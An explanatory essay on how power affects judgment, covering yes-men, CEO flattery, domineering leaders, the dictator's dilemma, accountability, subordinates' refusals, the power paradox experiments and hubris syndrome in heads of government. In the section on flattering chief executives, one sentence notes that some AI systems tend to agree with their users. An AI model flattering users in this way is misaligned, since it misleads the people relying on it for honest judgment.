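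The trouble starts when he gets a hint of her opinion, perhaps from her face during a presentation. Suppose that her impression and his research each miss the truth by a typical error of 1, that his guess about her impression misses it by 1 too, and that all these errors are independent. To get as close as possible to her figure, he should report:

report = ⅓ × his own research + ⅔ × his guess about her impression

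If she averages this report with her own impression, her typical error is 0.91. It would have been 0.71 if he had reported his research honestly, and 1 if she had never asked him. His wish to agree with her therefore removes about 70% of the benefit of asking. She couldn't recover that loss even if she knew exactly how far he leaned towards her, because she doesn't know what hint he picked up. His figure will also tend to be close to hers, so she may mistake it for independent confirmation.

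Paying a worker more for agreeing with his boss makes him work harder but also gives him more reason to guess what she thinks. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether and accept less effort in return for honesty. The theory also predicts more centralised decisions, because a boss gains little from consulting people who repeat her own opinion.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that firms can get both effort and honesty through "integrity contracts", under which an employee would do the research and report it truthfully. This solves the problem in theory, but a manager who bases bonuses on her general impression of people isn't using such a contract.

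Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which faces no such market pressure. He is probably right that governments get weaker feedback. But in Prendergast's model, even a firm that cares only about profit may tolerate some conformity, because getting rid of it means getting less effort from workers. Competition wouldn't remove it unless rivals had found a way to do so with less loss of effort.

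### Flattery of chief executives

Unlike the finance director, who only shades his figures, a flatterer praises the boss's judgment itself, and so may change what she thinks of it. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) used surveys of American chief executives, other managers and directors from 2001 to 2007 to study flattery and opinion conformity, which means telling someone that you share their opinion. According to Social Science Space, colleagues admitted to an average of 3.64 remarks in a year that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy. If that is the figure for each colleague, a chief executive with ten of them would hear about 36 such remarks a year, and people probably don't admit to all of them.

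Managers and directors ingratiated themselves more with chief executives of high social status, which Park and colleagues associate with prestigious board seats and elite degrees. They had good reason to do so. Earlier studies by two of the researchers had found that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were much more likely to be recommended for a seat on another company's board.

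Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident, in the sense that they rated their own strategic judgment and leadership more highly than their peers did. They were also less likely to change strategy when their company was doing badly. Roberto (2012), in a blog post about the research, notes that it found no direct link between flattery and company performance. That makes sense if flattery mainly makes people stick to their current strategy, which is harmful only when that strategy is bad.

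Flattery may also harm the person flattered. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012), an article from Stern's university, reports that highly flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to be dismissed. If a chief executive of such a company ordinarily had a 10% chance of being dismissed, a highly flattered one would have a chance of up to about 16%.

These surveys did not randomly assign chief executives to receive flattery. An overconfident executive who hates changing course may promote people who agree with her, in which case some of the flattery would result from her overconfidence. Flattery and overconfidence could easily cause each other. The study is still useful because it covers real executives and doesn't rely on participants writing an essay about power. People can also get flattery from machines, since some AI systems tend to agree with their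 users.

Praise is also a poor guide to what the flatterer thinks. An article in Becker's Hospital Review describes a survey of 3,895 pairs of chief executives and top managers, which found that managers who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive could come to resent them and criticise them to the press. Other people may notice the flattery before the leader does. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) found, across studies with 4,612 participants, that leaders who did favours for flatterers often looked naive to observers. An employee who sees a colleague get ahead this way also learns that flattery can be rewarded more than honesty.

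### Leaders who do all the talking

People may withhold information even when they want nothing from the boss, because she talks so much. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested this in three experiments with teams. In each, only some of the leaders wrote about a time they had power.

In one experiment, teams of three had half an hour to solve a murder mystery. Everyone had the same 45 clues, but the researchers divided another eight among the three members, so a team was unlikely to identify the murderer unless its members told each other what they knew. In another, teams of five or six took part in a simulated climb of Everest, and in the third, teams of four chose a finance chief from three candidates. The best candidate looked bad until people pooled their information. These are the results for teams with an official leader who received no special advice:

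| Task | Leader's share of talking: power essay | Leader's share of talking: no power essay | Team's success: power essay | Team's success: no power essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 33% | 19% | 59% of goals | 76% of goals |
| Murder mystery | 42% | 33% | 25% of teams | 75% of teams |
| Finance chief | 35% | 24% | 0% of teams | 56% of teams |

Leaders who hadn't written about power took roughly an equal share of the conversation. Those who had written about it took a good deal more, and their teams found them, or the discussion, less open. In the murder mystery, members of these teams learned an average of 4.2 of the eight scattered clues, compared with 5.4 in the other teams. With less time to talk, members might never mention a clue, even if the leader rejected none.

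In the murder mystery, the researchers also had some people write the power essay without making them the official leader. Their teammates found them slightly more domineering, but they talked only a little more than people who had written about the supermarket, and their teams did about as well. Tost and colleagues conclude that a domineering person can silence a team only if the others allow it, and that they allow it when the person has a title. The evidence is statistically borderline, but the conclusion would explain why being domineering does more damage after a promotion.

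Telling leaders that everyone on the team had something unique to contribute seemed to fix the problem. After that reminder, 50% to 60% of the teams choosing a finance chief got the right answer, whether or not the leader had written about power. But the task depended on pooling information, so the reminder more or less told leaders how to solve it.

I wouldn't put much weight on the size of these effects. The gap is nine teams out of 12 against three in the murder mystery, and five out of nine against none in the hiring task. The Everest leaders wrote their essays the day before, and also wrote about how the experience could inform the way they dealt with their team. They may have read that as a suggestion to take charge, especially as the other leaders wrote nothing. Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all three experiments, so the caution about her earlier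 paper with Tost and Larrick applies here too. Tost and colleagues cite other researchers' field studies, which found less learning in teams with steeper hierarchies. Those studies make the general idea more believable, but they can't show that the leaders' feelings were responsible.

### The autocrat's information problem

A ruler who can imprison his critics has a more serious version of the chief executive's problem. He cannot be sure how much support he really has, which Wintrobe (2001) calls the dictator's dilemma. According to an Independent Institute review of Wintrobe's book, most of a dictator's opponents pose as supporters because he can repress them.

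Suppose that all of a ruler's supporters cheer at a parade, along with one in ten of his opponents. If 60% of the population supports him, 64% will cheer, and if 30% does, 37% will, a difference he can see. He then starts arresting people who don't cheer, and 95% of his opponents cheer too. Now 98% cheer if 60% of the population supports him and 96.5% cheer if 30% does, so he could lose half his supporters without noticing.

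*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) points out that repression hides a dictator's true popularity from the opposition as well as from him, which helps him because his enemies can't easily tell whether a revolt would succeed. But he then has to choose between sending out the security forces against a threat that may not exist and holding them back from one that may be real.

A ruler may even accept worse information to stay in power. In a survey of research on nondemocratic politics, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use this trade-off to explain why dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence, and why they restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. A ruler who understands the trade-off will still base his decisions about the economy or a war on what the loyalists tell him.

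Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for his foreign policy. In personalist regimes, where one man dominates the party and the army, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a leader who is too eager to fight. Weeks finds that civilian dictatorships whose insiders can hold the leader to account start conflicts no more often than democracies do.

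This is some of the best evidence that constrained leaders choose differently, because it concerns decisions about war rather than lottery tickets. It doesn't show that constraint improves anyone's beliefs. Weeks also argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are more willing to use force, so part of the difference may come from the leaders themselves. It also matters who constrains the leader, because military officers are less sceptical of force than civilian insiders. A general who answers to other generals may get little discouragement from them. Countries with dangerous neighbours may also be more likely to end up under military rule, which would make juntas look more warlike than they are.

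### When answering for a decision improves it

Insiders who can remove a leader make him accountable, meaning that he expects to have to justify his decisions to people who can reward or punish him. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that whether accountability improves thinking depends on the audience and the timing. It does so most reliably when people learn about it before they have made up their minds. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision.

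A head teacher, for example, may have to explain her choice of reading scheme to the school's governors. If she doesn't know which scheme they prefer, she has to prepare for objections to all of them, and may discover a good objection. If she knows that the chair loves a particular scheme, the easiest thing is to choose it, which puts her in the same position as Prendergast's finance director. If she hears about the meeting only after buying the books, she will probably look for reasons why she was right, and may become more confident in a mistake.

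Thinking harder can also lead to worse judgments. People who expect to defend a judgment sometimes give weight to irrelevant details because they don't want to look as if they missed something.

People may shift towards their audience's opinion more at work than in the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

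Organisations can judge people by their results or by how they reached their decisions. The chief executive who will lose her job unless she produces a success is accountable for results, which makes a bad gamble attractive to her. If the board instead judged her on the evidence she used and the people she consulted, she would gain nothing from the gamble. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour this second approach, but warns that the experiments have blind spots. One danger is that people learn to produce an impressive file for a decision they have already made.

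For these reasons, a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea". Critics had demanded more of it after American agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The chapter recommends testing any new accountability system in controlled trials first.

Accountability seems to matter more for people with power. Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, found that powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they were accountable, while accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. The same team's earlier paper, *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (2010), bears more directly on judgment. In two experiments and a survey, power affected whether leaders followed their own beliefs about how a leader should behave or relied on outside information, such as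 how well they had performed. Power did not in itself make them more selfish. If powerful people rely more on their own beliefs, they have more need for someone to make them explain those beliefs.

### Subordinates who refuse

Boards and governors usually ask for an explanation before or after a decision, but the people who carry it out can interfere while they are doing so. A clerk can ask for the order in writing, point out that the form needs another signature, work slowly, tell a journalist or refuse. Tost and colleagues draw on an old idea in political thought that power depends on the consent of the people below, because those people outnumber the powerful and can band together against them.

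A leader can learn things from a refusal that she wouldn't learn from advice. A finance director has good reason to slant his estimate to please her, but someone who risks dismissal by refusing an order must think the order is very bad, or at least very bad for him. Refusal also slows down a leader who isn't listening, because she has to find someone else to do the job. While she looks, she may learn more or calm down.

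The number of people needed to carry out a decision therefore matters. Imagine that the owner of the online shop needs twenty clerks to close his customers' accounts, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. With only one clerk it is 10%, and with software agents that simply obey it is zero. Real clerks watch each other, so the chance for twenty could be much lower if they all wait for someone else to refuse first. One refusal won't stop the other nineteen, but the owner will at least learn that somebody thinks he is wrong.

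In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the third in line, carried out the order. But the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a national scandal, and within two weeks the government had appointed another special prosecutor.

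Subordinates can also be wrong to refuse, or refuse for selfish reasons. Teachers might obstruct a head's excellent reform because it means more work, and an army that ignores a foolish president may go on to ignore a sensible one. Refusal is most useful when it is risky enough that people save it for serious cases, but not so risky that nobody dares. A leader can avoid refusal by choosing subordinates who will never refuse, as dictators do when they appoint loyalists, but those people are also the least likely to tell him that an order is a mistake.

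## The power paradox: does power change people, select them or reveal them?

A leader whom nobody can refuse is especially dangerous if she has also stopped caring about other people. Dacher Keltner, one of the psychologists behind approach-inhibition theory, thinks this often happens to considerate people who gain power. In Fortune (2016), he wrote that people gain power through empathy, fairness and generosity, but lose these habits once they have it. He calls this the power paradox. For example, a teacher might become head of her school because she listens to her colleagues, but her new power might then lead her to stop. According to The Marginalian (2016), Keltner thinks people who change in this way damage their reputations and so lose some of their power.

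Keltner bases the first half of the paradox partly on his own studies of groups. In *How to Find Your Power* (2016), he reports that kind people who focused on others kept their power in schools, workplaces and military units. He has also traced who gossips about whom, and argues in Mindful's *The Power of Kindness* that groups give people power, rather than individuals simply grabbing it. *What Really Gives Us Power and Influence?*, an excerpt in AlterNet, adds the evolutionary argument that early humans could give power to people who served the common good because they lived in small groups whose members could band together against a bully.

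This argument applies less well to a company whose owner appoints the managers. Even when a group chooses its leader, she may be considerate only to the people who chose her. Keltner conceded in a PBS interview that the qualities that make us good for our own group may make us hostile to others.

For the second half, he can cite the experiment described earlier, in which students with a higher sense of power felt less compassion for a distressed partner. The Marginalian lists other evidence from his book, including findings that poor people give away a larger share of their income than rich people and that drivers of expensive cars treat pedestrians worse. But these findings are about wealth, and someone with an expensive car, such as a retired dentist, may have no power over anyone.

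The two halves of the paradox may not be about the same thing. In a review of Keltner's book, Berkeley Science Review (2017) reduces his twenty principles to two: groups reward people who advance the greater good with "status and esteem", and power leads to less empathy. Status doesn't always bring power, since a group can admire its kindest member and still give someone else control of the budget.

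### What would happen if power were a lottery

Keltner's explanation for callous leaders is that power changes people. Another possibility is selection, meaning that callous people are more likely to seek power or to get it. A third is exposure, meaning that the head was always impatient with her colleagues but hid it until she no longer needed their support.

Assigning power at random would help to separate these explanations. Imagine 100 people, half of them considerate and half selfish, who each decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. The considerate people give $5 and the selfish people give $3. Researchers then put some of them in charge of others by lottery and repeat the test. The amounts below are invented, but they show what each explanation predicts for the people who win the lottery:

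| | Considerate people give | Selfish people give | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | $5 | $3 | $4 |
| After, if power changes people | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| After, if only selection matters | $5 | $3 | $4 |
| After, if power exposes character | $6 | $2 | $4 |

Selection predicts no effect because a lottery doesn't favour selfish people. Exposure predicts a wider gap between the two kinds of people, but its effect on the average depends on how many there are of each. If 70 of the 100 were selfish, exposure would lower the average from $3.60 to $3.20, so a fall in the average doesn't prove that power changes people. To show that it does, researchers have to measure character before they hand out power, and then check whether considerate people get worse too.

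More than one explanation can be right. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, for example, treats openness as a trait that may both help people get managerial and professional jobs and increase once they have them.

### Do nasty people get ahead?

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) tested selection by giving personality questionnaires to American undergraduates and business students before their careers began, then measuring their power at work about 14 years later. A disagreeable person tends to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish. The first study followed 457 people, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second followed another 214 and also surveyed 540 of their coworkers.

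Disagreeable students did not end up with more power. The standardised effect of disagreeableness was 0.05 in the first study (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 in the second (−0.12 to 0.15). Extraverted students did gain more power, with effects of 0.25 and 0.24, so the method could detect an influence of personality. The result for disagreeableness was similar for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in more and less aggressive workplace cultures.

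The second study suggests that being disagreeable made no difference because two effects roughly cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, and intimidating behaviour went with more power (a correlation of 0.21). But they were also less caring and generous, and caring behaviour went with more power too (0.36).

These results count against the idea that leaders are often callous because callousness gets people promoted. They also fit poorly with the first half of Keltner's paradox, that groups give power to people who care about others. If groups did this, agreeable students should have gained more power, but they didn't. Anderson and colleagues conclude that organisations put nasty people in powerful positions at the same rate as nice ones.

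The correlation between caring behaviour and power is more favourable to Keltner, but the researchers measured both at the same time. A manager can help a colleague by giving him Friday off, which a waiter can't do, so power may make generosity easier.

The study also contains some evidence against the second half of the paradox, although Anderson and colleagues suggest that powerful people's bad behaviour may be a product of their power. They measured personality again at follow-up, and disagreeable people still had no more power than agreeable ones. If being disagreeable didn't help people gain power, and power then made people more disagreeable, the more powerful participants should have been more disagreeable by then. But the personality questionnaire relied on participants' own answers, and perhaps callous managers don't notice that they have become callous. Most participants were also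 around 38 and working in ordinary organisations, so the study can't show what happens to someone who runs a country.

Anderson cautions that the findings aren't directly about electoral politics, though he expects disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping the allies they need (Medical Xpress, 2020).

Organisations might still select for other traits that lead to bad behaviour. *Cheating at the Top* concludes that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. It treats dominance as part of extraversion, which did help people gain power in Anderson and colleagues' studies. People who want power may also already be less generous. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game depending on social presence* describes earlier research in which people with a strong desire for power kept more money for themselves. Selection could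 therefore produce selfish leaders even if being unpleasant doesn't help people gain power.

### Leaders who could pay themselves

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, came close to running the lottery described above. They randomly appointed some Swiss business students as leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would receive. The followers were in the same room but had no say and didn't know who their leader was.

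In the first experiment, each of 162 leaders made one choice. A leader could accept the default payments, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20 or more, or take an extra 50 points at a cost to the followers of 60. The last choice was selfish and also wasteful, because it reduced the group's total. Some leaders had three followers and others had one. Some also had a fourth option, which was to take an extra 150 points at a cost to the followers of 180. Bendahan and colleagues treated more followers and more options as more power. These are the estimated chances that a leader made one of the selfish choices:

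| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

This is much better evidence than an essay about having power. The leaders had real control, and they earned about $12 to $21 for roughly 15 minutes. Each leader saw only one version of the game, so they couldn't have known that the study compared different amounts of power.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and told them the results. About 81% chose the default payments, 16% chose the more generous option and only 3% chose the selfish one. All the leaders then began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen group of 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the extra selfish option in the third, while the others continued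 as before. These are the estimated chances that a leader chose selfishly all five times in a stage:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders whose power grew | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Many leaders chose selfishly even though they had just said that a responsible leader would not. Among leaders who had said this, 81% of those whose power grew chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. The first group was already slightly more selfish before its power grew, presumably by chance, so power may account for a little less than the whole gap.

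Bendahan and colleagues describe this as the corrupting effect of power over time. But the leaders who became more selfish also gained more power at each stage. The other leaders had complete control over a follower's pay for all 15 decisions and became no more selfish. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that holding the same power for longer makes people worse, though 15 decisions are far fewer than a leader makes in a career.

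It is also unclear whether the extra power changed anyone's character. A leader might feel as bad about cheating as about losing 100 points, however much she took. She would refuse an extra 50 points but take an extra 150, even though her conscience hadn't changed. Leaders with more followers may also have felt they were doing less harm to each person. In the second experiment, taking 50 points from a group with one follower cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10, but with three followers it left each of them with 50. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that real power often works this way, because an official who steals from the public takes very little from each taxpayer.

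That is a good reason to limit what leaders can take. It doesn't support the claim that power makes people less attentive, though, because the leaders could see exactly how much their followers would lose from each choice.

#### Honesty and testosterone

Before the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave the leaders a personality questionnaire and measured testosterone in their saliva to find out whether power affected some people more than others. Testosterone seemed to make a large difference. Extra power increased the growth in selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as among those one standard deviation below. A model that treated men and women as separate groups gave essentially the same result. This check was needed because the men had over five times as much testosterone as the women on average, so the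 comparison could easily have reflected other differences between the sexes.

The researchers couldn't assign people different levels of testosterone, so something correlated with the hormone may be responsible instead. Mead and colleagues (2018) built on the finding, predicting that gaining power would increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. In *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, Dolan (2018) reports that their study linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

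Honest people made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty didn't reliably weaken the effect of extra power. This fits the idea that power changes people better than the idea that it reveals them, because if power revealed people, honest leaders would be expected to resist its effect. Only 72 leaders received extra power, so the experiment could have missed some protective effect of honesty. Still, an organisation that chooses honest leaders would be unwise to stop checking the accounts.

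### When power exposes character

In other experiments, the effect of power did depend on character. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) compared communally oriented students, who are willing to benefit others, with exchange-oriented students, who want to keep their fair share of any benefits. According to *Cheating at the Top*, only the exchange-oriented students used power selfishly.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. According to Bendahan and colleagues' summary, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they had power. One explanation is that power strengthens whatever moral awareness a person already has. For example, a head who cares about fairness may think harder about it when she controls the budget, while one who doesn't may think mainly about getting a better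 office.

Tyler Sabey likewise compared power to caffeine in the article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, saying that power "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". His large meta-analysis found more helpful and more harmful behaviour among powerful people. But that doesn't show that kind people do the helping and selfish people do the harm. The same manager might be generous to her favourites and bully everyone else.

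Even when researchers measure character first, power may be changing some people and leaving others alone. Suppose that people with a weak moral identity become more selfish after a promotion. They may always have wanted to take more than their share, or the promotion may have made them believe they deserve it. Either would produce the same result. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could let people without power take money in complete secrecy. If the people who become selfish with power are equally selfish in secret, power is probably exposing them by removing the fear of consequences. If they behave well in secret, having power must have changed what they are willing to do.

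Bendahan and colleagues' findings on honesty are hard to reconcile with these studies. Perhaps a questionnaire about honesty measures something different from moral identity, or perhaps a moral character stops protecting people from the effects of power when there is enough money to be made. Power plausibly reveals what some people were already like, but there isn't yet a reliable way to predict which leaders will use it well.

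### Are powerful people less helpful?

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined experiments that temporarily made people feel more or less powerful and then measured helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour. It found no significant overall effect across 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. If power generally eroded concern for others, people made to feel more powerful should have helped less.

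The result didn't depend on whether researchers had used a method such as the recall prime or had assigned people to positions of power. Otherwise, weak primes alone could have explained the lack of an effect. For assigned positions, the average difference was −0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.15, so a moderate loss of helpfulness is still possible.

An average near zero can hide opposite effects, and Zhu and colleagues found signs of this. Power increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see it. When nobody could, power seemed to reduce helping by 0.37 standard deviations, though that estimate was not quite statistically significant. Power also increased helping when the appeal stressed what the helper would gain. Powerful people may therefore help partly to look good. If so, a manager who publicly pays for the staff party might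 be no more generous than anyone else when a colleague privately asks for a favour.

The evidence on visibility is more limited than it appears. It rests on ten effects, but four of them seem to come from two experiments that the researchers counted twice, once as unpublished work and once as a published article. The two versions have the same group sizes and proportions of women.

Zhu and colleagues also list more than a dozen negative effects whose confidence intervals contain only positive numbers, which is impossible. If the minus signs are wrong, the true average is more favourable to power than the one they report, but if only the intervals are wrong, the average doesn't change. Either way, the average doesn't show that power generally makes people less kind.

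The selfish choices in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments are compatible with power having no effect on helping. Someone can be as willing to help a colleague with a form as before and still take more money when a new position lets her. Experiments on helping usually give people power without making selfishness more profitable, so they test more directly whether power changes concern for others.

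#### Power without respect, and respect without power

Status may explain some of the conflicting results. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (Hadar, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 824 people. Those in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or provide help when doing so would not improve their reputation and might damage it. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people with little power.

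This may be because people with status have more to lose. A much-loved teacher may hesitate to report a popular colleague for bullying because the other staff could turn against her. The head can discipline him even if doing so makes her unpopular. Hadar and colleagues similarly found that, among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status took longer to speak up for a good cause. So some of the difference between power and status may come from status making people cautious, rather than from power making them kind.

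In another of their studies, 150 people divided money anonymously. Those who felt more powerful gave more, and those who felt they had more status gave less. This is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' results for unseen behaviour suggest, but it is only a correlation. Generous people may feel powerful because they feel able to do something for others.

Powerful people may behave worse when they lack status. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a survey of 78 full-time employees and an experiment with 142 people. In both, people with high power helped others less if they lacked status, but people with low power did not. A parking inspector who can fine drivers but gets only insults from them might become less willing to let anyone off. If this result holds up, it would suggest that some powerful people behave badly because they resent not being respected,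 rather than because they have stopped caring what others think.

### Which half is better supported

The first half of the paradox has somewhat better support, but only in a weaker form than Keltner's. People who behave in caring ways at work tend to have more power, and being nasty gives no overall advantage. But competence and building alliances are more strongly linked to power than caring is, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 in Anderson and colleagues' second study. An ambitious manager can be good at both without being especially kind, and people who were agreeable as students did not rise any higher than others.

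The second half of the paradox has the better experiment. Bendahan and colleagues assigned real power at random and found that it led to more selfish choices, which is a strong reason to expect some leaders to abuse a position that lets them profit at other people's expense. But the paradox claims that leaders lose the ability or the wish to notice what others feel, and the experiment is not evidence of that. Studies that bear more directly on this claim have mostly failed to replicate or found no overall effect, although a slower change over years in office remains possible.

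## Hubris syndrome in heads of government

Heads of government are an obvious group in which to look for such a slow change. David Owen, who knew several of them, trained as a neurologist before entering politics, became British foreign secretary in 1977 and later led the Social Democratic Party. He came to believe that some leaders' personalities change in office, and he named this change hubris syndrome, after the Greek word for an arrogance that invites disaster. *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Owen, 2011) defines a syndrome as simply a collection of symptoms that occur together more often than apart.

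In *Hubris syndrome: an acquired personality disorder?* (2009), Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson covered the US presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years, about 37 people. They couldn't examine any of them, so they relied mainly on biographies and other published accounts, though Owen also had personal contact with Tony Blair between 1998 and 2003.

In their view, the syndrome affects only people who have held substantial power for some time. It begins after they gain power and usually fades after they lose it. They proposed fourteen signs of it, five of which they called unique:

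| Concerns | Signs |
|---|---|
| Image | Sees the world as an arena for power and glory; acts in order to look good; cares too much about presentation |
| Identity and speech | Talks like a messiah; treats the nation's interests as identical to their own (unique); uses the third person or the royal "we" (unique) |
| Confidence | Trusts their own judgment too much and despises advice; feels almost omnipotent |
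| Accountability | Thinks they answer only to History or God; is certain of vindication there (unique) |
| Conduct | Loses touch with reality, often while becoming isolated; is restless, reckless and impulsive (unique); is too sure of being morally right to consider cost or practicality (unique); botches policies by neglecting the details |

"Unique" here means that Owen and Davidson found no equivalent among the personality disorders in DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. Of the other nine signs, seven match criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, one matches antisocial personality disorder and one matches histrionic personality disorder. It is doubtful that recklessness and impulsiveness belong among the unique signs, because DSM-IV already listed both as features of antisocial personality disorder. Owen's table instead matches those two features to another sign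 of hubris syndrome, loss of contact with reality.

To qualify, a leader must show at least three of the fourteen signs, including at least one that is unique to the syndrome. This threshold is low enough that a prime minister who fusses over photographs, times announcements to make himself look good and says "we" when he means "I" would meet it without having shown any bad judgment.

Suppose each sign has a one-in-ten chance of seeming to be present in a sensible politician's biography, independently of the others. About 13% of sensible politicians would then qualify as having hubris syndrome. If the chance were one in five, about 47% would. These figures are rough because the signs tend to go together, since someone who despises advice probably also trusts himself too much. But the number who qualify clearly depends a lot on how strictly someone applies each sign.

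Owen and Davidson can't have relied on the threshold alone, because Owen credits Franklin Roosevelt with "many hubristic traits" and still denies that he had the syndrome. They also excluded leaders with a history of depression or certain other illnesses, partly because it is hard to recognise the manic phases of bipolar disorder from a biography. They reached these verdicts:

| | Hubris syndrome | Hubristic traits only |
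|---|---|---|
| US presidents | George W. Bush | Theodore Roosevelt, Wilson, Franklin Roosevelt, Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon |
| UK prime ministers | Lloyd George, Chamberlain, Thatcher, Blair | Asquith, Churchill, Eden |

*Hubris syndrome* (Owen, 2008) named Lloyd George, Thatcher, Bush and Blair as cases, and Chamberlain was added a year later. According to the British Psychological Society, Bush was the only president considered a definite case.

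Other experts might list different leaders. Gerald Russell, a psychiatrist who reviewed Owen's work sympathetically, finds strong evidence of the syndrome in Nixon, especially after his re-election in 1972 (*Psychiatry and politicians*, 2011). Russell also describes Nixon as depressed, anxious and prone to misuse alcohol, which would seem to rule him out under Owen and Davidson's rules.

### Margaret Thatcher as a test case

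Thatcher was prime minister from 1979 to 1990. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2013), which Owen co-wrote, dates her first signs of hubris to the celebrations after the Falklands war of 1982. The signs then subsided, possibly because of the influence of her deputy, William Whitelaw. After he resigned in January 1988, her hubris increased and caused deep divisions in her cabinet. Her own MPs forced her out in November 1990.

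There is evidence of several of the fourteen signs in those last years. In 1989 she used the royal "we" when she told reporters, "We have become a grandmother." Her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, resigned that year because she wouldn't dismiss a private adviser who contradicted him. Geoffrey Howe, who had served in her cabinet since 1979, resigned a year later over her hostility to closer European union. She also pressed on with the poll tax, which charged most adults in an area the same amount regardless of income, despite warnings that it would be unworkable. It led to riots, and her successor abolished it. She seems to have despised advice and been too sure she was right to worry about whether her policies were practical.

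Lawrence Freedman, who wrote the British government's official history of the Falklands campaign, calls Margaret Thatcher's decision to fight an enormous gamble that happened to pay off (*Mental states and political decisions*, 2011). If it had failed, he thinks, people would still be debating her recklessness. She gambled again when she decided that Mikhail Gorbachev was a man she could do business with, and she was right about that too. If people count a gamble as boldness when it succeeds and as a symptom of hubris when it fails, their diagnosis depends partly on luck.

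The dates also fit Owen's account poorly. The cabinet approved the poll tax in January 1986, two years before Whitelaw left, and Thatcher won the 1987 election with it in her manifesto. Her impatience with colleagues predated her time in office. She told a newspaper in February 1979, about ten weeks before she became prime minister, that she couldn't waste time on internal arguments.

Margaret Thatcher may well have become more confident over the years, but her personality needn't have changed. In 1981, 364 economists signed a letter condemning her economic policy, and she believed that events had proved them wrong. By 1987 she had won a war and three elections. Someone who has repeatedly ignored warnings and succeeded has some reason to take the next warning less seriously.

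But luck can produce the same record. If 80 leaders each took three gambles at even odds, about ten would win all three by chance. Those ten would be likely to stay in office and attract biographers. They would also be likely to become overconfident, because they had learned the wrong lesson from their success rather than because they were ill.

The resignations of Lawson and Howe are the best evidence that Thatcher changed, because both had worked with her for years. But ministers who had tolerated her manner while she was popular may have stopped doing so once she was unpopular and they disagreed with her about Europe. Freedman accepts that she showed hubristic tendencies towards the end, but he objects that many of the signs are matters of opinion. Nobody has specified how much self-confidence is excessive, or how much concern with image is disproportionate.

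Kennedy's case even suggests that holding office can improve a leader's judgment. In April 1961 he approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, but in October 1962 he handled the Cuban missile crisis well. Russell attributes the difference to better medical care, since Kennedy had been taking a harmful mixture of amphetamines and steroids. Freedman's simpler explanation is that Kennedy failed to question the CIA and the military properly the first time and learned from it. If Freedman is right, another 18 months as president made Kennedy better at using advice.

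### Is it a separate disorder?

Neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11, the current American and international classifications, includes hubris syndrome. Russell wrote in 2011 that it would be surprising if the next edition of the American manual adopted it.

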